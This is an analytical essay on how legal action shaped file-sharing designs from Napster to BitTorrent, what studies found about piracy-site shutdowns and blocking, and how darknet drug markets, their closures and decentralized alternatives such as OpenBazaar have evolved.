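Any file-sharing system has to do three jobs: store the files, tell users which files are available, and connect a user who wants a file to a computer that has it. From 1997 onward, rights holders took legal action against whoever did one of these jobs, and the next popular system often gave that job to someone else. John Backus, who writes about peer-to-peer software, traces this sequence in *Resistant protocols*. The court rulings show fairly precisely what made an operator liable.

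### From websites to Napster

The earliest MP3 sites did all three jobs on one server. In 1997 David Weekly offered songs on a personal website at Stanford, and the university told him that his computer produced 80 percent of the traffic leaving campus. He took the site down when the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the American labels' trade body, asked him to, and dozens of others did the same.

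Link-only sites such as MP3Board then separated search from storage by listing songs that were stored elsewhere. If the RIAA forced a host to delete a file, the site's owner could link to another copy. But the list was still centralized, and the RIAA attacked it, arguing that MP3Board knew it was linking to pirate sites.

Storing the songs elsewhere was a weak defense. The Federal Court of Australia's *Universal Music Australia Pty Ltd v Cooper* (2005) concerned a site that linked to songs on other people's servers and let visitors add links. According to Caslon Analytics' *Filesharing*, the court held both the site's owner and the internet company that hosted it liable for authorizing infringement, and an appeal court upheld the ruling in December 2006.

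By then link-only sites had long since lost their audience to Napster and its successors. Napster's directory listed only songs on computers that were online at that moment, which got rid of dead links. Its founder, Shawn Fanning, said dead links had inspired him to create it. He seems to have wanted convenience more than legal protection, although the RIAA's takedowns had presumably caused many of the dead links.

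The Ninth Circuit applied two tests to Napster in 2001. A company commits contributory infringement if it knows that its users are infringing copyright and materially helps them. It commits vicarious infringement if it has the right and ability to supervise the users and a direct financial interest in what they do. The court thought Napster would probably be found liable under both tests at trial. The RIAA had told the company about more than 12,000 infringing files, and Napster could search its own directory for such files and block the people offering them. Napster's future revenue also depended on attracting more users, and more music drew them in.

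But the court refused to hold a company liable merely because its system's structure allowed infringement. This suggested a defense for anyone who could do without a directory, since they could say they didn't know what users were copying and couldn't stop it. Companies also had a perverse reason to avoid filters, because when Napster told the district court about its improved methods of blocking users, the judge treated this as practically an admission that it could police its service.

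### OpenNap

The simplest replacement for Napster was many smaller servers that worked the same way. In 1999 open-source programmers had worked out how Napster's software communicated and written OpenNap, which let anyone run a compatible server. Another program, Napigator, let users pick a server from a list that its operators compiled by hand. No single company controlled search any longer, but each server still held a directory, and the RIAA could still threaten its owner.

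After Napster closed, the RIAA sent takedown demands to the popular OpenNap servers. Backus reports that the number of users fell by 80 percent in less than six months. Having many operators did not protect the network, because the busiest ones were easy to find. A volunteer who earns nothing from a server also has little reason to risk a lawsuit over it.

Some of OpenNap's users probably moved to more decentralized networks, so the fall does not mean that 80 percent of them gave up file sharing. StreamCast and Grokster had both launched OpenNap services to attract Napster's users. Internal documents that the Supreme Court quoted in *MGM Studios, Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.* (2005) show that StreamCast planned to collect OpenNap users' email addresses and promote its main program, Morpheus, to them.

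### Gnutella and Kazaa

Gnutella had no directory, which made searching inefficient. If each computer were connected to four others and forwarded every request to the three that did not send it, one search could reach 4,372 computers after seven steps, and all of them would have to process it. On Napster, the same search took a single request to the company's servers. Gnutella was also awkward to use. Black (2000), in *Much Ado About Napster*, complained that it came with no instructions and was much less reliable than Napster.

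Kazaa used a system called FastTrack, which restored some of the hierarchy that Gnutella had removed. The software automatically promoted users' computers with fast connections and enough storage to "supernodes". Each supernode kept a temporary directory of the songs on ordinary users' computers nearby in the network, and passed searches on to other supernodes if necessary. If each supernode served 100 users, a search would need to reach only about 44 supernodes to cover the 4,372 computers in the Gnutella example.

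FastTrack was less decentralized than Gnutella and somewhat more popular. The Dallas Observer's *Industrial Evolution* reported that FastTrack's users traded more than a billion songs in August 2001, with Gnutella close behind, and that FastTrack was growing by 60 percent a month. The companies involved hoped that having no central directory would protect them. Jonathan Levinson, chairman of a firm behind one Gnutella program, told the newspaper that the network was "not policeable".

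### Why companies without a directory still lost

The defense worked at first. Grokster, which used FastTrack, and StreamCast, whose Morpheus program used Gnutella, won in a district court in 2003 and on appeal in 2004. The appeal judges reasoned that the companies had no central server through which they could learn of specific infringements, and could not supervise their users. They also relied on the earlier Sony video recorder ruling, which protected the sale of products with substantial lawful uses. According to the Congressional Research Service, the district court was the first to accept that defense for file-sharing software.

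The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision in 2005. It held that anyone who distributes a product with the aim of promoting its use for infringement is liable for the resulting infringement, a rule lawyers call inducement. Merely knowing that some customers will infringe is not enough for liability under this rule, and the Court did not declare the design itself illegal.

The evidence of intent came largely from the companies' own conduct. Both had courted Napster's former users, and neither had tried to filter out copyrighted songs. Both sold advertising, so they earned more when people copied more, though the Court said this alone would not prove an unlawful purpose. StreamCast's chief technology officer had said of the OpenNap service that "the goal is to get in trouble with the law and get sued", because a lawsuit would bring publicity.

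Later that year an Australian court had to decide whether Kazaa had a central server. The labels pointed out that its website displayed a running count of users online, which was hard to explain unless some computer was collecting the numbers. They also noted that new copies of the program came with a list of internet addresses to contact, and argued that the company must be running the computers at some of those addresses. Justice Murray Wilcox found these arguments forceful. But a Berkeley computer scientist who had studied the system said it had no central server, and Wilcox was not prepared to find him wrong.

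Wilcox (2005), in *Universal Music Australia Pty Ltd v Sharman License Holdings Ltd*, held six of the ten defendants liable for authorizing infringement, even though Kazaa did not run searches through a central server. They had long known what users were doing, had not adopted filters that would have reduced it, and had published a webpage headed "Join the Revolution" that attacked the record companies. He allowed Kazaa to continue if its owners adopted one of two technical controls. One was a keyword filter that new users could not switch off, combined with "maximum pressure" on existing users to upgrade. Kazaa's owners could add such a filter because they still controlled future versions of the software, even if they did not control searches.

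In *Kazaa goes the way of Grokster?*, Giblin-Chen and Davison (2006) saw this as a significant extension of the law. For the first time, an Australian court had suggested that it could stop a company distributing a product because buyers might use it to infringe copyright, even if the product also had lawful uses. They thought the most important open question was whether a company needed some control over its users before a court could find that it had authorized their infringement.

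LimeWire, a Gnutella program released in August 2000, lasted almost ten years before a federal court in New York ruled against it in May 2010. In an amended opinion in *Arista Records LLC et al v. Lime Wire LLC et al*, Wood (2011) held the company and its chairman liable for inducement. The labels' statistician had estimated that 98.8 percent of the files people tried to download were probably unauthorized. LimeWire had a copyright filter, but Backus notes that it was off by default. Under the reasoning in the Napster case, the ability to filter had counted against a company, and by this point failing to use a filter could count against it too.

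### How BitTorrent finds other users

Bram Cohen released BitTorrent in 2001 to address slow downloads rather than legal risk. When many people download a file from one server, each gets a slower connection. BitTorrent splits the file into pieces that downloaders send to one another, so a popular file can download faster. Facebook and Twitter used it to distribute software updates to their own servers.

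Cohen's program had no search function. Separate websites did that job, and a server called a tracker put users in touch with one another. A download in the original system worked like this:

1. The user finds the file on a search site and downloads a small "torrent file". It contains the tracker's address and a digital fingerprint, called a hash, for each piece.
2. The user's BitTorrent program, or client, contacts the tracker and identifies the torrent it wants.
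3. The tracker replies with the internet addresses of other computers sharing that torrent, known as peers, and adds the newcomer to its list.
4. The client connects to several peers, asks which pieces they have, and downloads different pieces from different peers. It checks each piece against its hash and starts offering it to others.

The tracker never handles the file, but in the original system a new user could not find peers if the tracker was offline. A distributed hash table (DHT) removes this dependence by spreading the tracker's list across users' computers. Each computer has a random ID number, and each torrent has a number in the same range, calculated from its contents. The computers whose numbers are closest to the torrent's number keep the list of its peers.

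To see what "closest" means, suppose the numbers have four binary digits and the torrent's number is 1011. A computer numbered 1010 differs only in the last digit, which is worth 1, so its distance is 1. A computer numbered 0011 differs only in the first digit, which is worth 8, so its distance is 8. The first computer is closer, so it would keep the list. BitTorrent uses the same rule with numbers that have 160 binary digits.

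To find peers, the client asks the closest computers it has on record for the addresses of computers that are closer still, and repeats this until it reaches those with the list of peers. Each round should at least halve the remaining distance, so a search among 10 million computers would take about two dozen rounds at most. Gnutella would have had to query thousands of computers to search a network a fraction of that size. The DHT is much more efficient because the client is looking up a specific torrent. It cannot easily handle a vague search such as "songs by Madonna", so users still need a search site.

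Magnet links reduced what that site had to provide. A magnet link contains the torrent's number, which the client uses to find peers in the DHT and get the rest of the torrent file's information from them. Once connected, peers can also share the addresses of other peers, a feature called peer exchange. A new client still needs the address of at least one computer already in the network, so programs usually come with a few built in, as Kazaa did.

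### The Pirate Bay takes itself apart

Hollywood never pursued Bram Cohen's company, BitTorrent, the way it had pursued Napster or Kazaa. Cohen had condemned infringement, and the company's search engine removed infringing files. Rights holders went after search sites and trackers instead, and their threats to sue led hundreds of sites to close.

The Pirate Bay, a search site founded in Sweden, originally ran a tracker too. It later stopped and listed several outside trackers in each torrent, typically five, so that new users could still join a download if one closed. It then replaced torrent files with magnet links, after which the site no longer had to store the information a client needed for a download or connect users to one another.

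The Pirate Bay made its servers harder to seize. In 2012 it moved them to commercial cloud providers in two countries, and the providers did not know what they were hosting. The site kept its own routing equipment in front of the servers to hide their location. If a server lost contact with this equipment for eight hours, it shut down, and nobody could get into it again without an encryption password. The site's operators also published archives of its torrents so that other people could rebuild most of the index after a successful raid.

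After these changes, one famous search website remained. Internet providers could block it, and a court could link it to particular people. Its founders went to prison. Backus concludes that decentralization lowers the risk for the activists who run the most exposed parts of an illegal service, but doesn't make the service unstoppable, because somebody still has to be willing to take that risk.

### Only as decentralized as necessary

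Backus calls each successful design the "minimum viable decentralization" for surviving under the law of its time. Every job that an operator gives up makes a system harder to use or improve, so he expects users to choose the most convenient design that the authorities have not yet shut down. He argues that the most popular systems were never the most decentralized. This fits Kazaa's success against Gnutella, as well as the case of Freenet, which went further in resisting censorship but appealed mainly to a minority who cared about privacy. It also explains why The Pirate Bay kept listing trackers, which made downloads a bit faster, even though the DHT could work without them.

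One weakness of the thesis is that nobody knows how much decentralization a service needs to survive until a court has ruled or a service has closed. OpenNap seemed decentralized enough, but it wasn't. It is also unclear whether Grokster and Kazaa lost because they were too centralized. Different marketing might have helped them more than a different network. BitTorrent was in many ways more centralized than Kazaa, as Backus acknowledges, but its creator did not encourage piracy and left the incriminating job of running a pirate search site to others.

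Copyright scholar Rebecca Giblin argues in *Code Wars*, a book Backus draws on, that courts kept having to revise their tests because the law relied on assumptions from the physical world that do not always hold for software. The main precedent for the Napster ruling, for example, concerned a flea market whose operator could have thrown out vendors of counterfeit recordings. The judges described Napster's directory as part of the "premises" that the company could police, but nobody owns the premises of a network made up of its users' computers.

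Judges also assumed that a tool for mass copying would be expensive to make and distribute, so its maker would be a business seeking profit. But Cohen needed little besides his own time to write BitTorrent, and he gave it away. Other programmers then produced hundreds of compatible clients, which Giblin thinks is why Hollywood did not attack BitTorrent as it had attacked Kazaa. If it had sued one client's developer, users would still have had the other clients.

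The 2005 rulings partly closed this gap, because a company with no premises can still reveal its intentions in emails and advertisements. The rulings are much less useful against a programmer who has no advertising revenue and has never encouraged anyone to infringe.

### Did the lawsuits cause the designs?

The dates do not fit a simple story in which each court ruling prompted programmers to invent the next system.

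| Design | First available | Main legal action |
|---|---|---|
| Napster | June 1999 | Lawsuit in December 1999; injunction in July 2000 |
| OpenNap | 1999 | Takedown demands after Napster closed |
| Gnutella | Early 2000 | Ruling against LimeWire in 2010 |
| FastTrack | 2001 | *Grokster* and Kazaa rulings in 2005 |
| BitTorrent | 2001 | Action against search sites and trackers |

All five designs existed by the end of 2001, about three and a half years before the Supreme Court's ruling on inducement. Gnutella appeared before the injunction, so the injunction cannot have prompted it. The lawsuit could have, since the labels filed it on 6 December 1999 (Patel 2000, the district court's opinion), before Gnutella appeared. The lawsuit is a less plausible explanation for BitTorrent, which Cohen built to move large files efficiently.

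Lawsuits had a clearer effect on which designs people used. Two days after the injunction, Black wrote that more than a dozen copycats were already competing for Napster's users, who had stayed out of habit until the service was in danger. A year later Eric Scheirer, an analyst at Forrester Research, told the Dallas Observer that the courts had shut down a legally vulnerable network and let less vulnerable ones grow. He called it "almost an explicitly Darwinian process". If he was right, the crackdown could have decentralized file sharing without leading anyone to invent anything new.

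Some evidence suggests that the law also influenced designs. Kazaa's lawyers claimed that a central server would have needed one of the largest concentrations of computing power in the world. Wilcox was unconvinced, because a server could have handled just the directory while users sent songs directly to each other. Kazaa could therefore have had a central directory, and may have gone without one out of legal caution or to avoid paying for servers.

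The Pirate Bay is a better example because, while courts and police were closing similar sites, its operators replaced parts that already worked. But they had more than one motive. They also promoted the DHT and peer exchange as a way to make downloads faster and more stable.

If Napster had won its case, it would probably have kept most of its users for some time, because its central directory was easier to use than Gnutella. The legal campaign helped to replace it with systems that had fewer companies to sue, but these systems let investigators see users' internet addresses. At the Kazaa trial, a witness from MediaSentry, a firm that worked for copyright owners, said the firm ran 500 to 600 scanners that searched the network as ordinary users did and recorded the address of anyone offering a listed song. BitTorrent also exposes its users, since a tracker or distributed hash table (DHT)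 gives peers' addresses to anyone who asks, including investigators.

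## What shutdowns did to the amount of piracy

Lawsuits changed which file-sharing systems people used, but it is harder to tell whether people copied less. The best evidence comes from later action against particular websites, where researchers had comparison groups.

By 2011, a lot of film and television piracy went through two kinds of website. Cyberlockers stored large files that anyone could upload. Linking sites, also called streaming sites, listed films and sent viewers to a cyberlocker, where they could often watch without downloading the whole file. In a 2011 German survey of people who used unlicensed services for films and series, about 80 percent mainly used these websites and 2 percent mainly used BitTorrent (cited in Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, *Catch Me if You Can*, 2018).

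### The closure of kino.to

On 8 June 2011, German police seized kino.to, a linking site that received about 79 percent of the country's visits to unlicensed streaming sites. Aguiar and colleagues measured the effect using a year of browsing records from 20,000 people, 5,000 each in Germany, France, Italy and the UK. People outside Germany had almost never visited kino.to, so the researchers used changes in their browsing to estimate what Germans would have done without the raid.

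By that comparison, Germans' visits to pirate sites fell by only 4.5 percent on average. Kino.to's own users, about one in six of the German sample, cut their visits by 27 percent, far less than if nobody had switched to another pirate site. The drop was largest in the first five weeks, and visits partly recovered after that. Germans as a whole did not visit legal film services more often than before.

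The raid also seems to have led some new people to piracy. Among Germans who had never used kino.to, those who read about its closure increased their visits to pirate sites by about 35 percent more than those who didn't. The effect came mainly from articles claiming that viewers faced no legal consequences, and partly from articles that named alternative sites.

Publicity of this kind could produce a hydra effect in the strong sense. But only about 100 people in the sample were non-users who read the news, and some of them may have clicked on the articles because they were already curious about streaming. Across all Germans who had never used kino.to, visits rose by 0.8 percent, far too little to offset the fall among its former users.

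The raid had a larger effect on the structure of the market. A new site called kinoX.to appeared after four weeks. Eight weeks after the raid, it had about a third of the visits, an older rival called movie2k.to had another third, and 17 smaller sites shared the rest. Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares in percent. A single site with all the traffic scores 10,000, and four equal sites score 2,500. The index for German streaming piracy fell from about 6,500 to about 2,000, then rose to about 3,000 by the end of the year.

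Aguiar and colleagues expected the next raid to cost more and achieve less, because most of the audience was no longer on a single site. The market had fragmented but not decentralized, since each successor was still a central website that its owner could switch off.

### The closure of Megaupload

Kino.to was easy to replace because the films were stored on cyberlockers, which stayed online. In January 2012, the US Department of Justice shut down a cyberlocker, Megaupload, which reportedly accounted for 4 percent of the world's internet traffic. The shutdown took about 25 million gigabytes of files offline and broke links to them on other sites.

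*Gone in 60 Seconds* (Danaher and Smith, 2014) examines the closure of Megaupload using three major studios' weekly digital film sales and rentals in 12 countries. In the month before the closure, fewer than 2 percent of American internet users had visited Megaupload or its sister site, compared with nearly 17 percent in Spain. If the closure turned some pirates into customers, sales should have risen more in countries where more people had used the sites, and they did. The paper estimates that the closure raised the studios' digital film revenue by 6.5 to 8.5 percent over the next 18 weeks. The same pattern did not appear a year later, so it was probably not seasonal.

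Higher sales don't measure how much piracy fell. The extra purchases and rentals were few compared with the number of people who had lost access to Megaupload. The rest could have found another pirate site, bought DVDs or gone without, and these groups can't be separated in the studios' figures.

The closure did deter some other operators. Within days, according to Aguiar and colleagues, the rival cyberlockers Filesonic and Fileserve stopped letting people download files uploaded by others, which made them useless for piracy. This was a diffusion of benefits, since the raid had not targeted either company. But new cyberlockers also began entering the market faster, so the operators who backed down did not leave a lasting gap.

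### Blocking one site or many

Authorities often can't seize a website in another country, but they can order internet providers at home to block it. The site stays online, and people can still reach it through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be somewhere else. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) studied three rounds of blocking in the UK. Because nearly everyone faced the same blocks, it compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had used them little or not at all.

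The data for the 2014 round were individual records from 24,620 people. The data for the earlier rounds were averages for ten groups of at least 200 people, sorted by how often they had visited the blocked sites.

| Sites blocked | Effect on other pirate sites | Effect on paid streaming sites |
|---|---|---|
| The Pirate Bay (2012) | More visits to other torrent sites | No lasting change |
| 19 sites (2013) | Fewer visits to cyberlockers, no fall at torrent sites | About 8% more visits by affected users |
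| 53 sites (2014) | Fewer visits | 7–12% more visits by affected users |

The most likely explanation is the effort of finding a substitute. When only The Pirate Bay disappeared, many of its users probably knew another torrent site. When 19 or 53 sites disappeared together, users also lost the familiar alternatives, and a paid service became more attractive than searching for an unknown site that might carry malware. Fear of punishment fits the results less well, because it should also have reduced visits to torrent sites in 2013. Only cyberlocker visits fell, as we would expect if people had lost the linking sites that led them there.

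Danaher and colleagues compare the 2012 block of The Pirate Bay to cutting off one of the Hydra's heads, because they think it scattered piracy without reducing it. But their averages are hardly evidence that other sites completely replaced it. The heaviest users' monthly visits to The Pirate Bay fell from about 231 to about 12, while their visits to other torrent sites rose only from 80 to 103. These figures don't prove that the users copied less, since one visit can lead to many downloads or none, and the count may have missed some copies of the blocked site. *Website Blocking Revisited*, an earlier account of the research, reports that the 2012 block had a small effect on total piracy.

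Each round of data ends three months after the blocks, when some people may not yet have found a new site. The size of the 2014 fall in visits to other pirate sites is also uncertain, because heavy users had already begun to visit them less. The Carnegie Mellon research program behind these studies receives gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America, the Hollywood studios' trade body, although the researchers report that the association had no control over their work.

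### Suing individual users

The recording industry also threatened and sued people who shared songs. Bhattacharjee, Gopal and colleagues examined the effect in *Impact of Legal Threats on Online Music Sharing Activity* (2006). According to Danaher and colleagues, the study found that the highly publicized threats made people less inclined to share infringing files, but that most of the material remained available.

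Both results can be true because a song stays available as long as a few people share it. If 1,000 people offer a hit single and 900 stop, anyone who wants it still has 100 sources, but a rare recording shared by one person disappears if that person is scared off. Lawsuits can therefore deter many individuals while making little difference to someone looking for popular music.

The threat also has to remain credible. A Swedish law that made it easier for rights holders to take file sharers to court raised music sales by 36 percent for six months, but sales then returned to normal because enforcement was lax. In France, a system of two warnings followed by a penalty, such as the loss of internet access, raised digital music sales by about 25 percent. These are sales figures too, so they are only indirect evidence about copying. Action against users was also expensive and unpopular, and rights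 holders increasingly targeted websites instead.

### What legal streaming did

Some of the fall in music piracy came from better legal services. Aguiar and colleagues cite Aguiar and Waldfogel's finding that Spotify, which offers music by subscription or free with advertisements, significantly reduced music piracy. They also describe an experiment in which American television programs disappeared from Apple's iTunes store. Piracy of those programs rose, while their DVD sales at Amazon did not change.

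Between 2008 and 2012, the rate of music piracy in the Netherlands fell from 35 percent to 23 percent, while video piracy rose from 11 percent to 18 percent. Faster internet connections can't explain why the two moved in opposite directions. Differences in legal services may, since surveys suggested that people found legal music better than legal video on price and availability. The fall of 12 percentage points gives only a rough idea of how much Spotify may have reduced music piracy, because other legal services were improving too.

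More recent traffic figures fit this explanation, but the decline has not been steady. According to MUSO's *2025 Piracy Trends and Insights* (2026), visits to music piracy sites partly recovered between 2021 and 2023, when legal streaming was already widespread. They then fell again, by 40 percent in 2025 alone. Many of the remaining visits go to tools that extract songs from legal streaming services.

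### Piracy traffic in 2025

MUSO, a company that sells anti-piracy services, counted 185.6 billion visits to piracy websites in 2025, down 14.2 percent from 216.3 billion in 2024. Television accounted for 45 percent of the visits and publishing, mostly Japanese comics, for 35 percent. MUSO had also reported a decline for 2024, which seemed to contradict much of the other data on piracy, according to Piracy Monitor's *MUSO says 2024 piracy was down somewhat from 2023, except for publishing*. MUSO's figures also leave out paid pirate subscriptions and television boxes, so people who switched to those would appear to have stopped pirating.

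Streaming made up 50.2 percent of visits and downloading 49.8 percent. About 70 percent of the download visits were to publishing sites, so these figures don't show how visits divided between central websites and peer-to-peer networks. For film and television combined, downloads of every kind made up only about 9 percent of roughly 100 billion visits, so torrent sites received at most that share. Their share of viewing could be larger, because one visit to a torrent site can supply a whole series, while a visit to a streaming site may supply a single episode.

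### What the return to central websites means

Lawsuits helped move file sharing from Napster to networks with no central directory, but much of the later audience for films and television chose websites with owners and servers. Most of these users did not stay with decentralized networks, even though BitTorrent still worked and was free. Streaming sites were more convenient, and their operators found another way to survive raids.

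Linking sites survive because they are easy to replace. A new site can copy the links without storing any films. On a linking site much like kino.to, researchers found a median of 48 alternative links to the same content, so losing one cyberlocker rarely makes a film unavailable. But the sites depend on their visitors' habits. According to MUSO, 57 percent of visits to piracy sites come from people who go straight to an address they know, which may be why blocking many familiar addresses at once worked better than blocking one.

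The evidence does not support a strong hydra effect, in which shutdowns increase the total amount of piracy. Studies found that closing kino.to reduced piracy slightly and that blocking many British sites reduced at least some kinds of it. None found an increase in the total, although none followed users for much more than six months. Over longer periods, legal services may have mattered more than enforcement, at least for music.

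Streaming made viewers harder to deter because, unlike BitTorrent users, they do not reveal their internet addresses to one another and are therefore harder to identify. In 2011, German newspapers also disagreed about whether watching was illegal. Operators became easier to deter because they are again people with money and freedom to lose. Kino.to earned an estimated €150,000 a month from advertising, and courts sentenced six of its managers to prison terms of up to four and a half years.

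Those sentences have not stopped others from taking the same risk. Solon (2026) reported that the ten largest pirate sports sites in a British study drew 1.6 billion views in the first half of 2025, and that unlicensed gambling companies provided much of the sites' money. When rights holders get one of these sites taken down, alternatives appear quickly.

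## What replaced Silk Road

Buying drugs from an anonymous stranger takes much more trust than downloading a shared song, because the drug buyer has to pay before the parcel arrives, while the downloader pays nothing. Silk Road opened in February 2011, and Soska and Christin (2015), in *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem*, call it the first successful anonymous market online. It worked much like eBay, and its large successors kept most of that design.

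### How a darknet market works

Darknet markets run on Tor, software that relays traffic through several computers to hide where a site and its visitors are. Sellers, usually called vendors, post listings with prices and photographs and mostly ship the drugs by ordinary mail.

The market usually holds the buyer's payment in escrow until the buyer confirms that the order has arrived, then passes it to the vendor minus a commission. If the two sides disagree, the market's staff decide who gets the money. The buyer also leaves a review, which helps later customers choose a vendor. Researchers use these reviews to estimate sales, as in the HollandOnline case. In *Traveling the Silk Road*, Christin (2012) examined more than 24,400 items this way and estimated what the sellers and operators earned.

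One operator therefore controls the servers, listings, reviews, disputes and money in escrow, while vendors control their own stock and deliveries. In June 2017 Dutch police took over a market called Hansa and ran it for nearly a month, which shows how much power the operator has. According to Ladegaard, the police collected information on users who had failed to encrypt their messages properly and banned the sale of fentanyl, an extremely potent opioid.

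### From Silk Road to BlackOps

The table lists some of the best-known markets and how each one ended. In an exit scam, the operators close the site and leave with their customers' money.

| Market | Closed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Silk Road | October 2013 | Police seizure |
| Silk Road 2.0 | November 2014 | Police seizure |
| Evolution | March 2015 | Exit scam |
| Agora | August 2015 | Voluntary closure |
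| AlphaBay | July 2017 | Police seizure |
| Dream Market | 2019 | Voluntary closure |
| Archetyp | June 2025 | Police seizure |
| Abacus | July 2025 | Suspected exit scam |

Silk Road 2.0 opened a month after the FBI closed the original. Nearly a year later, Ladegaard found at least 84 of the old site's vendors selling there, about 15 percent of the total. The true number was probably higher, since some vendors would have changed their names. After police seized Silk Road 2.0, 298 of its 672 recent vendors sold on Evolution and 357 on Agora. Some may have used both, and some were probably selling there before the seizure.

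A few sellers seem to have lasted longer than any market. Czech police accuse one couple of selling drugs on the darknet for at least 13 years. Centrum.cz's *Přes 2400 darknetových obchodů s drogami odhalila česká policie a celníci* reports that the husband allegedly appeared in turn on Silk Road 2.0, Pandora, AlphaBay, Wall Street Market and DeepSea.

In the years after Dream Market closed, police seized DarkMarket and the Russian-language Hydra Market. DarkMarket had almost 500,000 users, according to ITPro's *World's largest dark web marketplace taken offline*. Archetyp opened in 2020 and attracted more than 600,000 users before police arrested its suspected administrator in Barcelona and took its servers in the Netherlands.

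Many of Archetyp's vendors went first to Abacus and TorZon, as Fares describes in *An archetypal drug market*. Within weeks, Abacus users were having trouble withdrawing money. The administrator blamed the rush of new customers and an attack on the site, but Abacus vanished in early July. Another large market, MGM Grand, also closed. A new market, BlackOps, opened that month with about 42,000 listings and grew to about 64,000 by the end of November. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) names BlackOps, TorZon and Nexus as the markets with the most listings at the end of 2025. Investigators have since traced vendors on another market, DrugHub, according to El Cronista's *Dark web crackdown*.

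Listings are a poor measure of trade volume because a vendor can post the same offer on several markets. Another of the men Czech authorities arrested in 2026 had allegedly sold on seven markets since 2024.

### Why the type of closure matters

When police seize a market, they may also get its records. In November 2026 Europol announced 354 arrests of vendors and buyers in Operation TorNado, which targeted users of five markets that were already offline (Help Net Security, *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado*, 2026). An exit scam leaves the operators free, with money to start again. They can take the money only because a centralized market has them hold it for everyone.

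Operators who close voluntarily may escape for years. Agora's operators asked users to withdraw their money and said they were worried that weaknesses in Tor could reveal the market's servers. Dream Market's operators announced a closing date in advance. Police arrested its suspected main administrator nearly seven years after it closed, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Suspected darknet 'Dream Market' admin nabbed in international sting*. Prosecutors allege that he returned to the market's old cryptocurrency wallets in 2022 and later turned some of its commissions into gold bars.

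The categories overlap, because an operator may run away with the money out of fear of the police. Cybernews' *Top bitcoin-powered darknet Abacus suspected an exit scam* reports that TRM Labs, a blockchain analysis company, suspects this happened at Abacus. Archetyp's fall had made Abacus a more obvious target, and its operators probably decided to leave while they could. Europol has also noticed administrators planning their shutdowns in advance so they can disappear at the first sign of trouble. Counting only seizures would therefore understate the effect of enforcement, though the police shouldn't get credit for every exit scam, since stealing millions of dollars is tempting anyway.

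Counts of successor markets have a similar problem, because some of the new sites are fake. Within 48 hours of Archetyp's seizure, scammers had put up fake relaunches such as "Archetyp V2". A count of new markets that week would have included these sites, which existed only to rob Archetyp's customers.

### More markets with the same design

People often claim that Silk Road's successors became more distributed, which is true of the number of markets. Silk Road had only one competitor in the months after it opened. From February 2014 to June 2018, Ladegaard counted an average of about 18 markets at a time. Ouellet and colleagues describe the history of these markets as a move from a centralized to a decentralized economy, which is right in the sense that no single operator could stop the whole trade.

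As with German streaming sites, the number of markets grew, but their design did not become more decentralized. Every market in the table was a central site that its operators could close, whether or not they took the money.

Even the spread of activity across markets has not been steady. TRM Labs estimated that Abacus had 70 percent of the Western darknet market in 2024. That share alone puts the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the concentration measure used for German streaming piracy, at 4,900 or more, which is higher than the level for streaming piracy after the kino.to raid. Europol nevertheless sees a trend toward smaller, specialized markets, because few now last long enough to build a large audience.

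A clearer change is that vendors depend less on any one market. Archetyp encouraged new vendors to carry over their reputations by posting cryptographically signed proof of who they had been on other markets. When it closed, vendors began reappearing on forums within hours to reassure their customers. Many users gathered on the forum Dread and planned their next move through encrypted messages. Fares argues that police should concentrate on these shared tools instead of closing one market after another. Dread would be easier to attack than the signed proofs, because it is a central forum and nobody can shut down a vendor's ability to sign a message.

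### Removing parts of the operator's job

Some attempts to decentralize took only one job away from the operator. With multisignature escrow, that job is holding the money. The buyer, the vendor and a moderator each have a digital key, and any two of the three can release the payment. Normally the buyer and vendor release it together. If they disagree, the moderator sides with one of them. A moderator who disappears can't take the money, and the other two can still complete the deal.

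Some darknet markets have offered this kind of escrow, with the operator as the moderator. The operator cannot steal the money alone but could still conspire with a dishonest vendor to take it, and the police can still seize the website.

A vendor shop is a website for a single seller, who pays no commission and can't lose money in a market's exit scam. Buyers give up the protection of a neutral party, so these shops suit vendors who already have a good reputation. Europol said in May 2025 that sellers were moving to small independent shops to avoid fees and lower their risk of detection, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Dark Web Sting Sees 270 Arrested*. Ladegaard found an earlier rise from five shops in late 2014 to as many as 24 before the AlphaBay seizure, but counted only 10 in June 2018. Each shop is centralized, but closing it stops only one vendor.

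Sales through messaging apps need no market website, but they depend on the app. The largest known markets on Telegram deal mainly in services for fraudsters, such as stolen data and money laundering, so they are not direct replacements for Silk Road, but they show how centralized this kind of trade can be. One of them, Huione Guarantee, had processed more than $27 billion in transactions when Telegram closed it in May 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Scam Marketplace Tudou Guarantee Shutters Telegram Ops*. Its merchants moved to Tudou Guarantee, another Telegram market, in which Huione had bought a 30 percent stake five months earlier.

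Tudou was also centralized. Elliptic, which traces cryptocurrency, saw activity in Tudou's main administrative wallets drop suddenly in January 2026, just after the arrest of Chen Zhi, the chairman of a Cambodian conglomerate that the US and UK had sanctioned over scam compounds. Tudou then stopped trading in its public Telegram groups. But Telegram can be a choke point for these markets only if it is willing to act against them. Elliptic's Tom Robinson said in The Hacker News' *Tudou Guarantee Marketplace Halts Telegram Transactions After Processing Over $12 Billion* (2026) that Telegram was no longer doing so, and that Xinbi Guarantee, another market it had disrupted, had recovered and grown.

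### OpenBazaar

OpenBazaar went much further by doing without a central server. The programmer Amir Taaki created the first version at a Toronto hackathon in April 2014, in response to Silk Road's closure. He called it Dark Market, though it was unrelated to the DarkMarket that police later seized. New developers renamed it OpenBazaar and aimed at legal trade. By June 2015 they had $1 million from investors including Andreessen Horowitz, as Roberts (2015) reported in *OpenBazaar founder*. The finished software came out in April 2016, and drug listings appeared within hours, according to CoinDesk's *Hours After Launch, OpenBazaar Sees First Drug Listings* (2016).

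The table compares it with an ordinary darknet market.

| Job | Ordinary darknet market | OpenBazaar |
|---|---|---|
| Storing listings | Operator | Sellers and other users |
| Search | Operator | Anyone who runs a search engine |
| Holding payments | Operator | Nobody alone, if the sale has a moderator |
| Settling disputes | Operator | A moderator chosen by the seller |
| Expelling cheats | Operator | Nobody |

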